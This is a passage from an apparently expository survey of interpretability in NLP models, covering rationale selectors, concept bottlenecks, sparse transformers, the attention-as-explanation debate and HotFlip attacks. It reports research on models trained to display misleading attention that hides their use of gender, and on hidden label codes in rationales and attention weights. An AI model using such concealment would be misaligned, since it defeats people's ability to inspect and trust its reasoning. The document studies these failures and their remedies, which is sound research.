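Another design uses part of the input as the explanation. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector processes the whole text and marks each word to be kept or dropped. The predictor receives only the kept words, called the rationale. The researchers used about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for aspects such as appearance and smell. For a five-star appearance rating, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

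Let z_t be 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it does not. If ŷ is the predicted rating and y is the reviewer's rating, the cost of a selection is

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ_1 Σ_t z_t + λ_2 Σ_t |z_t − z_t−1|

The first term is the rating error, the second counts the kept words, and the third counts switches between kept and dropped words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. Training includes no examples of correct rationales, so nothing in the loss requires the kept words to be a reason for the rating.

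Keeping a word is a yes-or-no choice, so the gradient cannot pass through it, as with hard alignment. Lei and colleagues therefore have the selector output a probability p(z|x) for each possible selection z from a text x, draw a few selections at random, and estimate the gradient for the selector's parameters θ from

∂E[cost]/∂θ = E[cost · ∂ log p(z|x)/∂θ]

where E is the average over selections. A step against this gradient makes cheap selections more probable relative to expensive ones.

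This worked well on the beer reviews. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model based on attention. The selector scored 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. So joint training can produce a readable intermediate result. But the measure only checks whether a word comes from the right sentence, and a selector that kept only that sentence's full stop would presumably score just as well.

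### How a private code develops

Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, showed that a rationale can satisfy the selector's objectives without explaining anything. For example, the selector could keep only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The rationale would be one word long, and the predictor could always recover the label from it. The selector could also signal the label by keeping a comma for negative reviews and a full stop for positive ones.

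A small example shows how training can lead to such a code. Suppose half the reviews are positive, every review contains both commas and full stops, and the selector keeps one punctuation mark per review. At first its choice is almost random, but by chance it keeps the full stop in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. Punctuation is unrelated to the label in the original reviews, but a review whose full stop was kept has a 0.6 probability of being positive, and the predictor can lower its error by learning this.

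Once it has done so, the selector's choice affects the error. For a positive review, the error is −log 0.6 = 0.51 if the selector keeps the full stop and −log 0.4 = 0.92 if it keeps the comma. Training therefore makes the full stop more likely for positive reviews and, by the same calculation, the comma more likely for negative ones. As the association strengthens from 60% to 70% and then 80%, the predictor relies more on the punctuation, and the difference between the two errors grows. Eventually the predictor is right whenever the selector, which reads the whole review, can distinguish positive from negative. The final error doesn't show whether the selector is using this code or choosing a meaningful rationale, just as it doesn't show whether a model uses h or Ah.

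*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the cause in terms of probabilities. The predictor should learn P(Y|Z), the probability of a label Y given some words Z, but it actually learns P(Y|Z, g), where g is the selector that chose the words. The two can differ even if the dataset contains no misleading correlations. In one example, which the researchers admit is cherry-picked, the selector chose a single full stop as the rationale, and the predictor still judged the beer's appearance correctly.

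They also trained a selector to keep a random 10% of each review, without any reward for accuracy, and trained a predictor on the result. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence about the label. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so some of its training accuracy probably came from memorisation. The experiment shows how readily a predictor learns meaningless patterns, but it is weaker evidence that a stable code develops.

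Words that a rationale model drops can still affect its prediction, although supporters of these models say they cannot. The predictor never receives the dropped words, but the selector does, and they can determine whether it keeps a comma or a full stop. In that case, the opaque part of the computation has moved from the predictor into the selector.

How easily a code develops depends on the task and the design. Yu and colleagues suggest that detailed ratings give the selector more feedback than a positive or negative label, which would help explain the good results of 2016. In their own tests with two labels, the original design reached 82.1% accuracy from a tenth of the words, compared with 87.6% from the full text, and 86.1% of the selected words came from the right sentences. When they gave the selector a label predicted from the full text, which made it easier to encode the label directly,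 accuracy rose to 87.1%, but the share of words from the right sentences fell to 68.4%.

### Attempts to prevent private codes

If the selected words are only a code for the label, the real evidence must still be among the words the selector dropped. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third network that predicts the label from the dropped words, and trained the selector to make this network fail. Accuracy stayed at 86.2%, and the share of selected words that came from the right sentences rose back to 85.7%.

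They also tested the method on reviews they had cut down to the sentences about appearance. Without the third network, a classifier that saw only the dropped words reached 85.8% accuracy, close to the 87.0% that the predictor reached from the rationale. With the third network, the classifier's accuracy fell to 73.6%, which means that much of the evidence was still outside the rationale.

*FR* (2022) tested a design in which the selector and the predictor share one encoder. The test started the selector in a skewed state that encourages private codes. In the most skewed setting, the ordinary design still had 87.6% accuracy, but its rationales scored only 8.8 out of 100 for agreement with human ones. The shared encoder had 84.8% accuracy and scored 51.0 for agreement, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the model with the worse rationales.

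Other methods remove the advantage of using a code. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) trains rival selectors to choose words from texts of one class that look like evidence for the other. A rival can easily imitate a code based on commas, because every text has them, but praise is harder to find in a negative review. Liu, Niu and colleagues train an attacker to find words that push the predictor towards the wrong label, and then train the predictor to treat those words as uninformative. They report better rationales than recent competing methods, but they also cite Zheng and colleagues (2022), who argued that some earlier remedies cannot guarantee that codes won't appear.

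### Concept scores that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model is more strictly controlled because its middle stage has labels. The first stage outputs a score for each concept on a list that people wrote, and the classifier receives only these scores. For a restaurant review, the concepts might include "mentions the food" and "complains about the service". A user can read the scores, correct a wrong one, and see how the answer changes.

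A concept score is a real number, so it can contain more information than the concept it stands for. Suppose two reviews mention the food and get scores of 0.97 and 0.91. A person would read both as "yes". But if the first stage is also trained on the final error, it may learn to give 0.97 to favourable reviews and 0.91 to unfavourable ones. The concept error stays small, at 0.03 and 0.09, and the classifier can work out the overall opinion by checking whether the score is above 0.94. This problem, called leakage, makes the explanation "positive because it mentions the food" false, even though every concept score is correct.

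Developers could round the scores to 0 or 1, but this discards uncertainty and blocks the gradient. They could also train the first stage on the concept labels alone and then freeze it. The final error would then no longer shape the scores, but the scores might still contain extra information by accident.

Information also bypassed the readable part of language models that used SoLU, an activation function designed to make units easier to interpret. SoLU has no labelled concepts. Barez and colleagues explain that it instead makes the units in a layer compete, so that a few strong ones dominate, and more of these have a single recognisable meaning. But many of the weaker units still mix several features at low strength. The normalisation step that follows can amplify them again, which makes the mixed information available to later layers.

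### Speech recognisers trained in stages and end to end

Speech recognition allows a direct comparison because researchers can train the same network both in stages and end to end. In *End-to-End Neural Segmental Models for Speech Recognition* (2017), Tang, Lu and colleagues used TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which experts have marked every phoneme (a basic speech sound such as "k" or "t") and its timing. The first stage of the network, the encoder, processes the recording in short slices called frames. In staged training, it learns to name the phoneme in each frame, so people can read and check its output. The second stage, the decoder, groups the frames into a sequence of phonemes.

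The table gives the percentage of errors in the final phoneme sequence for one version of the network. The researchers used the development recordings to choose between settings and kept the test recordings for the final measurement.

| Training method | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder first, then frozen while the decoder learns | 21.3% | – |
| Same, followed by joint training of both stages | 18.1% | 20.9% |
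| End to end from the start | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| End to end, with frame labels as a second task | 16.8% | 19.3% |

In the last row, both stages learn together from the error

λ L_final + (1 − λ) L_frames

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary end-to-end training. With frame labels, the best setting was λ = 0.84, which still trains the encoder partly to keep its phonemes recognisable.

Freezing the readable encoder increased the development error by almost four percentage points compared with end-to-end training. Using the frame labels as a second task did not increase the error. The 0.2-point improvement on the test recordings is too small to mean much with only 192 utterances. A different second task, which uses the order of the phonemes but not their timing, lowered the test error to 18.5%. Training in stages also sometimes helped the network learn. With one of the error functions, end-to-end training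 from random parameters failed, with an error of 74.7%, while staged training followed by joint training reached 24.4%.

Tang and colleagues measured only recognition errors, so their comparison doesn't show whether the staged networks were easier to understand. They suggest that these networks might be, and that errors in end-to-end systems are harder to diagnose. The frozen encoder has a clear interpretation because it was trained only on frame labels. After joint training, someone would have to check whether its outputs still stood for phonemes.

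### The cost in labels

In these experiments, labelling the middle stages usually reduced accuracy little or not at all. The most faithful module network scored three percentage points lower than the plain transformer on the photographs, and there was no loss on DROP or TIMIT. Obtaining the labels is the bigger problem. For the photographs, Subramanian and colleagues took labelled boxes from another dataset and derived their programs from question breakdowns that online workers had written. For speech, marking the time of every phoneme is slow and expensive, and the boundaries are often ambiguous.

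All these tasks also have intermediate steps that a person can name. For example, answering a question about black dogs requires finding the dogs. Large language models, however, learn to continue arbitrary text, and there is no agreed list of steps for doing that. Designers of readable language models have therefore mostly restricted the form of the computation and looked for meanings in it afterwards.

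### Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, from full matrices to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units. Sparsity also removes most of the freedom to change coordinates, because multiplying a sparse matrix by an arbitrary matrix A would fill in most of the zeros.

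To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they fixed all other units at their average values. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

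The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. Near the input, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might have been able to trace the circuit without knowing the task.

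The researchers used their explanation of a second circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The test was demanding because the explanation had to be right about inputs that the researchers had not used to find it, and few of the other models with readable stages have passed a test this demanding.

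The method needs no labels for the inner stages, but sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, sparser weights also make the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable language models. Not every circuit was simple. The one for brackets involves parts with about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and some concepts were still spread over several units that also did other work.

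They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, between the hidden states of the two. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over a bridge to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, but the approach could let researchers use sparse models to study dense ones without replacing them.

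A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights in one of these code models and in a small model trained on simple stories. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of the dense models tested for comparison. All of these models are still very small; the dense control, Pythia-70m, has about 70 million parameters.

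Barez and colleagues describe several other designs. One replaces a transformer's feed-forward networks with a small selection of learned linear operations, so that a researcher can study an operation such as "add 3" directly, although their matrices are hard to analyse. Another, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, puts a learned curve on every connection. People can plot these curves and sometimes replace them with formulas, but nobody has convincingly shown that such networks work at the scale of large language models.

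The approach in the survey that needs the fewest resources starts from a trained language model. Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one so that each attention head drew on only a few tokens, and its performance stayed close to the original. This suggests that many of the original attention weights were redundant. The fine-tuning also made it easier to trace how features in different layers influence one another, because fewer components lay between them.

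## Whether attention shows which words the model used

Attention seemed to offer an intermediate stage that people could read, without the labels or restrictions that other designs require. A model with attention computes a weight for every word whenever it runs. A researcher can print a review with the heavily weighted words in a darker colour, or draw a grid in which "apple" lines up with "fruit", and the result seems to show which words the model used. Liu and colleagues regarded attention as the only intermediate layer that experts could interpret.

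To read such a picture as an explanation, we have to assume that the vector at a position still represents the word at that position and that a larger weight means a larger influence on the answer, but end-to-end training does not guarantee either.

### Attention and word alignment in translation

Researchers can check attention weights independently in translation, because people can mark which words in a sentence and its translation correspond. Older statistical systems computed these alignments as a separate step. End-to-end systems do not, as the tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains, so any alignment found in their attention weights is a by-product. Bahdanau and colleagues looked at sample sentences and judged their model's alignments linguistically plausible.

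*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) was the first paper to measure how well attention aligns words over a whole test set. The researchers made their models reproduce the reference translations of 508 English–German sentence pairs with known alignments, and linked each translated word to the source word with the largest attention weight. The alignment error rate, which is 0 when all links match the known alignments, was 0.39 for attention over the whole source sentence and 0.34 to 0.36 for attention over a short window. The Berkeley Aligner, a conventional alignment program, scored 0.32, so attention came fairly close even though its training did not reward correct alignment.

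Some of attention's errors were systematic. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares attention with the links from a conventional word aligner and shows a case in which attention appears to be off by one position throughout. Someone who took those attention weights literally would match every word with its neighbour's translation. This probably happens because a recurrent encoder reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a hidden state at each step. The state at position 6 therefore also contains information about word 5, and attention can pick up word 5 there.

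Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, wrote that the alignment quality of attention was still very low. They added a penalty to the training error when attention departed from known alignments, which improved both the alignments and the translations from Chinese to English. This is the same remedy as training a `find` module on labelled boxes, except that a conventional aligner can supply the labels automatically.

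But attention can differ from human word alignments and still be faithful to the model. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that transformers systematically misaligned words because much of the attention fell on uninformative source tokens. They also found that the models used these tokens to regulate how much the source sentence and the words already translated each contributed to the next word. They still consider attention weights well suited to explaining the model's predictions.

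### Changing the weights without changing the answer

Text classification has no reference alignments. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, instead asked whether attention agrees with other measures of importance, and whether different attention weights would change the model's answer. Their main model combined a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, with attention and a linear classifier. They trained it to classify sentiment, news topics and diagnoses, to answer questions, and to label sentence pairs from SNLI.

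"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention and by the gradient of the output with respect to each word, keeping the attention weights fixed when computing the gradient. It compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For a BiLSTM, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. For a simpler encoder that transforms each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Ranking words by how much the output changed when each was deleted gave similarly weak agreement with attention for the BiLSTM, from 0.05 to 0.44.

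Jain and Wallace then altered the attention weights of trained models. A BiLSTM scored one film review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and its attention weights highlighted the word "waste". Shuffling the weights among the words changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the score by no more than 0.01. For this review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead and still produced a score of 0.01, although "waste" and "was" can't both be the main reason for the verdict.

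Very different weights gave almost the same output for many examples in the other datasets too. One exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where moving the weights did change the answer. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are strong signs of the disease.

They warn that gradients are not a ground truth for importance, and that many irrelevant words can lower τ. But these words can't account for the whole result, because agreement was much closer with the simpler encoder on the same texts.

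### Why the answer barely moves

The difference between the encoders suggests that the trouble starts before the attention step. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that with a linear classifier the final score is itself a weighted average:

s = Σ_i α_i s_i

Here α_i is the attention weight on position i, and s_i is the score the classifier would give if all the weight were on that position.

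Take the review "Dreadful film", and let a higher score mean a more negative verdict. Suppose that "dreadful" has a score of 1.0. The encoder has passed much of its meaning on to the next position, so "film" has a score of 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and then with the same weights swapped, the final score is

0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91

If the model converts scores into probabilities with a sigmoid, the probability of a negative verdict falls from 73% to 71%. But the highlighted word in the picture is now "film". If the encoder had kept the words separate, "film" might have had a score of 0. The same swap would then have lowered the final score from 0.90 to 0.10 and the probability from 71% to 52%.

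Tutek and Šnajder found that BiLSTMs often resemble the case with mixed words. In one of their news classifiers, the state at a single position gave the predicted class a probability of 0.89 on average, where 0.5 would be neutral. They attribute this to the fact that no training objective applies to individual words, so the state at "film" can represent something other than "film".

The basic decomposable attention model avoids this problem because its encoder processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace did not test models of this type, so their title claims more than they showed about the kind of model Liu and colleagues had discussed. However, the decomposable model's optional intra-sentence attention mixes information between words again.

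### Erasing the most heavily weighted parts

Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They tested only whether attention ranks the hidden states by their importance to the classifier, regardless of what the encoder had done to the words. They set some of the attention weights in a trained model to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and ran the classifier again. The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp.

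In one design, attention combines words into sentence vectors and then sentence vectors into a document vector. Removing the sentence with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the documents, neither removal changed the predicted class. This is partly because the documents are redundant. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

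Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time, starting with the largest attention weight, until the predicted class changed. They compared this with removing items in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the class with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models that applied attention directly to all the words of a document, they often had to remove a large share of the words before the class changed. In such cases, even a correct ranking would give a person too many words to consider.

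They also varied how far the encoder mixed the words. An encoder that combined each word only with its near neighbours needed far fewer removals than a recurrent one. With no encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. But in the models that applied attention to all the words, accuracy was 3 to 6 percentage points lower without an encoder than with a recurrent one.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

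Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no model had produced the altered weights. A model's attention and classifier learn together, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the model and chose new ones for each text separately. An average IMDb review has 179 words, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so it is unsurprising that other weights can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might provide one valid explanation among several.

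Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) proposed four tests for deciding whether attention can serve as an explanation on a given task. In one, they trained a model with equal attention weights on all positions. On two news datasets this lowered F1, their measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01, so the model hardly needed attention there, and the weights could explain little about its predictions. On the diabetes records F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

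In another test, they trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. The weights stayed surprisingly similar on single sentences from film reviews (SST). They varied widely on records without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the attention weights of a trained BiLSTM to a simple network that processes each word separately. Arbitrary weights should not help this network. The table shows its F1 with weights from different sources. The weights in the last row come from the remaining test, in which they trained a complete model to copy the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible.

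| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three datasets and practically tied on anemia, so they evidently mark words that matter for the task. This is weaker than faithfulness, because it doesn't show that the BiLSTM itself depended on those words. "Dreadful" would help the simple network even if the BiLSTM had spread the word's meaning over the whole review.

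The copying models matched the original's accuracy on all four datasets with clearly different attention, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Tutek and Šnajder doubt that these smaller differences are much of a defence of attention. A copy also has to repeat the original's mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention.

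Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter think attention can still provide a plausible rationale, but they accept that the existence of alternative attention weights should make anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction cautious. Jain and Wallace's stricter standard applies where faithfulness matters.

### Models trained to show misleading attention

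Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can hide a model's use of certain words. They chose a list of words and added a penalty to the training error:

R = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention weight on the listed words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At a = 0.5 the penalty is 0.69λ, and at a = 0.01 it is 0.01λ.

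In one task, the model read a short biography and decided whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers had removed many female surgeons and male physicians to strengthen the link between gender and occupation. An ordinary BiLSTM was 96.4% accurate and put 50.3% of its attention on words that indicate gender. With the penalty, this share fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model trained on biographies without these words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model must still have been using gender.

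Three graduate students then looked at 50 predictions from each model, with the words shaded by attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They also rated, from 1 to 4, whether the shading captured the real factors behind the predictions. The ordinary model scored 3.00 and the penalised model 2.67.

In a second task, where the label depended entirely on pronouns such as "he" and "she", a penalised BiLSTM still got over 99% right after the researchers had set the attention weights on all the pronouns to zero, because its encoder had passed the pronouns' information on to neighbouring words. A model without an encoder fell to about 50% in the same test. Its pronouns had small weights, but their embeddings had grown longer during training, which made up for the small weights. A vector that is 100 times as long contributes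 as much at a weight of 0.01 as the original does at a weight of 1. So a word with a small weight can make a large contribution even without an encoder to mix information between words.

The method didn't always work. On film reviews with an unrelated sentence attached, hiding the attention on the review lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%. The accuracy of BERT, a larger transformer, stayed above 90%. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so these experiments don't show how often attention is misleading without it. They are still a strong reason not to accept a developer's attention maps as proof that a hiring model ignores gender.

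### Information carried by the weights

Attention weights can also give the classifier information that the weighted words do not contain, just as a selector can signal the label by keeping commas for negative reviews and full stops for positive ones. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, built a model that computed its attention weights from a whole IMDb review but could place them only on the first five tokens and on four added tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". These four letters were the same for every review, so they contained no information about any particular review.

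For positive reviews, the model placed 68% of the weight on "A". For negative reviews, it placed about 93% on "B", "C" and "D". A classifier that added up the weighted vectors could recognise the label from the dominant letter. The model had used the real evidence to compute the weights, but a picture of the weights doesn't show that evidence. Bai and colleagues suggest that this use of the letters started from a slight asymmetry in the pretrained embeddings, where "A" is a little closer to "good" than to "bad" and the other letters are a little closer to "bad".

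The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the first five tokens of a review rarely contain its verdict, so the model had few better places to put its attention weights. The percentages also come from the training reviews. But the mechanism requires only an attention stage with access to the whole text and a classifier trained together with it.

Bai and colleagues tried two remedies. One is to train the classifier with random weights, freeze it, and only then train the attention stage, so that the two can't agree on a code. The other gives each training example the importance

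P(y) / P(y|m)

where y is the label and m is the pattern of attention weights. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of those with most weight on "A" are. A positive review with this pattern then counts 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times, and a negative one counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. Both labels now have the same total importance, and the pattern no longer predicts the label.

With random weights, the letters' share of the attention fell to 7% for positive reviews and 21% for negative ones. With reweighting, it was about 7% for both. The remedies also helped a separate network that chose ten words to explain the label another classifier gave a review. When this network received the label as an input, the classifier gave the same label from the chosen words 48.8% of the time. Training first with random choices raised this to 97.1%, and reweighting raised it to 94.3%.

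### Keeping hidden states close to their words

Tutek and Šnajder worked on the mixing in the encoder. They added a penalty for the distance between each hidden state h_i and the embedding e_i of the word at that position:

(δ/T) Σ_i ‖h_i − e_i‖²

T is the number of words, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. If the hidden state for "film" has to stay close to the word's own embedding, it has less room for the meaning of "dreadful". An alternative method hid some words during training and had the model predict them from the hidden states as a second task.

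On IMDb reviews, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in the ordinary BiLSTM and by 43.3 points in the one with the distance penalty. Without shuffling, the penalty lowered F1 only from 88.3 to 87.1. In the news classifier, the penalty reduced the average probability from a single position from 0.89 to 0.62, much closer to neutral. Tutek and Šnajder count the greater sensitivity to shuffling in favour of attention, because fewer alternative sets of weights lead to the same answer. However, they had no human labels for the relevant words, and they say the method is by no means foolproof.

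Attaching the original embedding to each hidden state, or adding it in, had much less effect on most datasets. A transformer's residual stream also carries the original embedding as part of a sum, but the embedding's presence alone doesn't stop other words from dominating a position.

Attention was a weaker guide to which words the model used when the model had more layers. In preliminary tests on IMDb reviews, shuffling the ordinary model's attention weights lowered its score by 1.4 points with three recurrent layers, compared with 13.4 with one. With the distance penalty, shuffling lowered the three-layer model's score by 21.3 points, about half the drop with one layer.

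### Tasks that depend on attention

Attention is better evidence of which words a model used when the model needs to find something specific. A classifier that reads a single text can often gather the information it needs for its label in every hidden state, and Tutek and Šnajder cite work by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) in which replacing the learned attention weights in such models did not affect performance. For questions about news articles, however, Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights made it hard to preserve the output, presumably because answering each question requires a particular name from the article.

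The evidence is weaker for sentence pairs. Gradients agreed with the effect of deleting a word considerably better than attention did on all of Jain and Wallace's datasets except SNLI. The average correlation between attention and the effect of deletion was about 0.44, which is still far from close agreement.

In Pruthi and colleagues' English–German translation models, learned attention gave a score of 24.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Equal attention weights gave 18.5, and no attention gave 14.9. Although learned attention improved translation, its weights could still be misleading about which words the model used. A penalty that cut the attention on the corresponding source words from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered the BLEU score only to 23.7. On an artificial task of reversing a sequence, where the correct alignment is known, models put 0.01% of their attention on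 the right tokens and still got 99.8% of the output right.

### Attention in large transformers

A modern transformer computes many sets of attention weights for each position. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a small model by current standards, has 28 layers with 24 attention heads each, which makes 672 sets per position. Heads in later layers combine states that earlier layers have already mixed many times. Bai and colleagues also cite Clark and colleagues' finding that a surprisingly large amount of BERT's attention falls on commas, full stops and a marker that separates sentences.

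According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), the value of attention weights as evidence about a model's behaviour is still contested. The paper notes that the dispute has been based largely on encoder models in classification tasks, and it extends the question to models that write text, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. It moves 16% to 24% of the attention and checks whether the behaviour changes in the predicted direction. This is a better test than comparing two rankings of the words, because both rankings could be wrong.

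*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes produce a word that the user has told them to avoid. In the cases where most failures occurred, the share of attention on "Do not" was 0.006 both when the model failed and when it obeyed. The share on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few important heads, but they rule out the simple explanation an attention map would suggest, that the model failed because it gave too little attention to "Do not".

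The paper calls attention weights a routing signal. A weight indicates how strongly a head draws on a position, but not what information the head takes from that position or whether later layers use that information. In the quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues traced, for example, the weights led back to the opening mark but did not show that the head copied its type.

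## Why a sentence cannot be changed by a small amount

Researchers can study which words a model used by changing the input and watching the output. Because words are discrete, researchers can only replace or delete "good" in "The film was good". Either edit produces a different sentence, which may have a different correct answer.

Attribution methods score each input word by how much it contributes to the output. Many of these methods come from research on images, as Belinkov and Glass note. Because a word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, the methods need a substitute for that small change when they are applied to text. Some use the slope of the output at a word's embedding, some follow a path from an empty input to the real one, and others delete words.

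### Near in the embedding space, far apart in meaning

Take a classifier for film reviews whose embeddings have only two numbers:

good = (1, 0), fine = (0.6, 0.6), bad = (0.9, −0.3)

The distance from "good" to "bad" is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32, and the distance from "good" to "fine" is √(0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.72. The smallest change to "good" therefore reverses the verdict. Real embeddings can have this problem too. Methods such as GloVe place each word according to the words around it, and "good" and "bad" fit into most of the same sentences.

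Distances also depend on the choice of coordinates, which the final error only partly determines. If we multiply all three vectors by the matrix A = [[3, 2], [0, 1]], they become (3, 0), (3, 0.6) and (2.1, −0.3). The nearest word to "good" is now "fine", at a distance of 0.60, while "bad" is 0.95 away from "good". As with the states h and Ah, the model can still give each review the same answer as before.

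### Estimating the effect of a swap

The gradient is more informative than distance, because it describes how the output changes in each direction. Suppose that at "good" the gradient of the score for a positive verdict is g = (0.5, 1.0). The estimated effect of swapping one word for another is

(new − old) · g

For "bad" this gives (−0.1, −0.3) · (0.5, 1.0) = −0.35, and for "fine" it gives (−0.4, 0.6) · (0.5, 1.0) = +0.40. Unlike the distances, these estimates stay the same in the new coordinates, because the gradient changes along with the embeddings.

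The estimate assumes that the slope at "good" continues all the way to the new word. Suppose the full formula for the score is

f(x) = 0.5x_1 + x_2 − x_2²

The scores are then 0.50 for "good", 0.06 for "bad" and 0.54 for "fine". Swapping in "bad" lowers the score by 0.44, close to the estimate. Swapping in "fine" raises it by only 0.04, a tenth of the estimate, because the slope flattens between the two words. An engineer can get a better estimate for a pixel by changing it less, but the swap from "good" to "fine" cannot be made smaller.

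*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to find edits that make a text classifier fail. It replaced the score with the training error and looked for the swap with the largest estimated increase. There are about 333,000 ways to replace one of the nine words in "A boy ate an apple" and "A kid ate fruit" with another word from SNLI, and testing each one would take a separate run of the model. HotFlip estimates the effect of every swap with one forward and one backward run, then repeats the procedure from the most promising edits.

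HotFlip mainly tested a news classifier that reads individual characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about the Soweto township changed the classifier's prediction from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. By changing at most a tenth of the characters, the method fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when success required a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong answer. People who classified the same kinds of text had a median accuracy of 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered ones.

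An edit that is small for a reader can be large for the model. When one letter was changed to turn "local" into "loral", the words with vectors closest to that of "loral" included "moral" and "coral", but "local" was not among the top five.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words, using a classifier for film reviews. To preserve the meaning, they required the two words to have similar embeddings (a cosine above 0.8) and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. They found a successful edit of one or two words for only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier got right. In one negative review, the edit changed "good" to "terrific". The figure may be low because the classifier was robust to such swaps, but the rules also left few swaps to try.

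### Integrated gradients and the empty sentence

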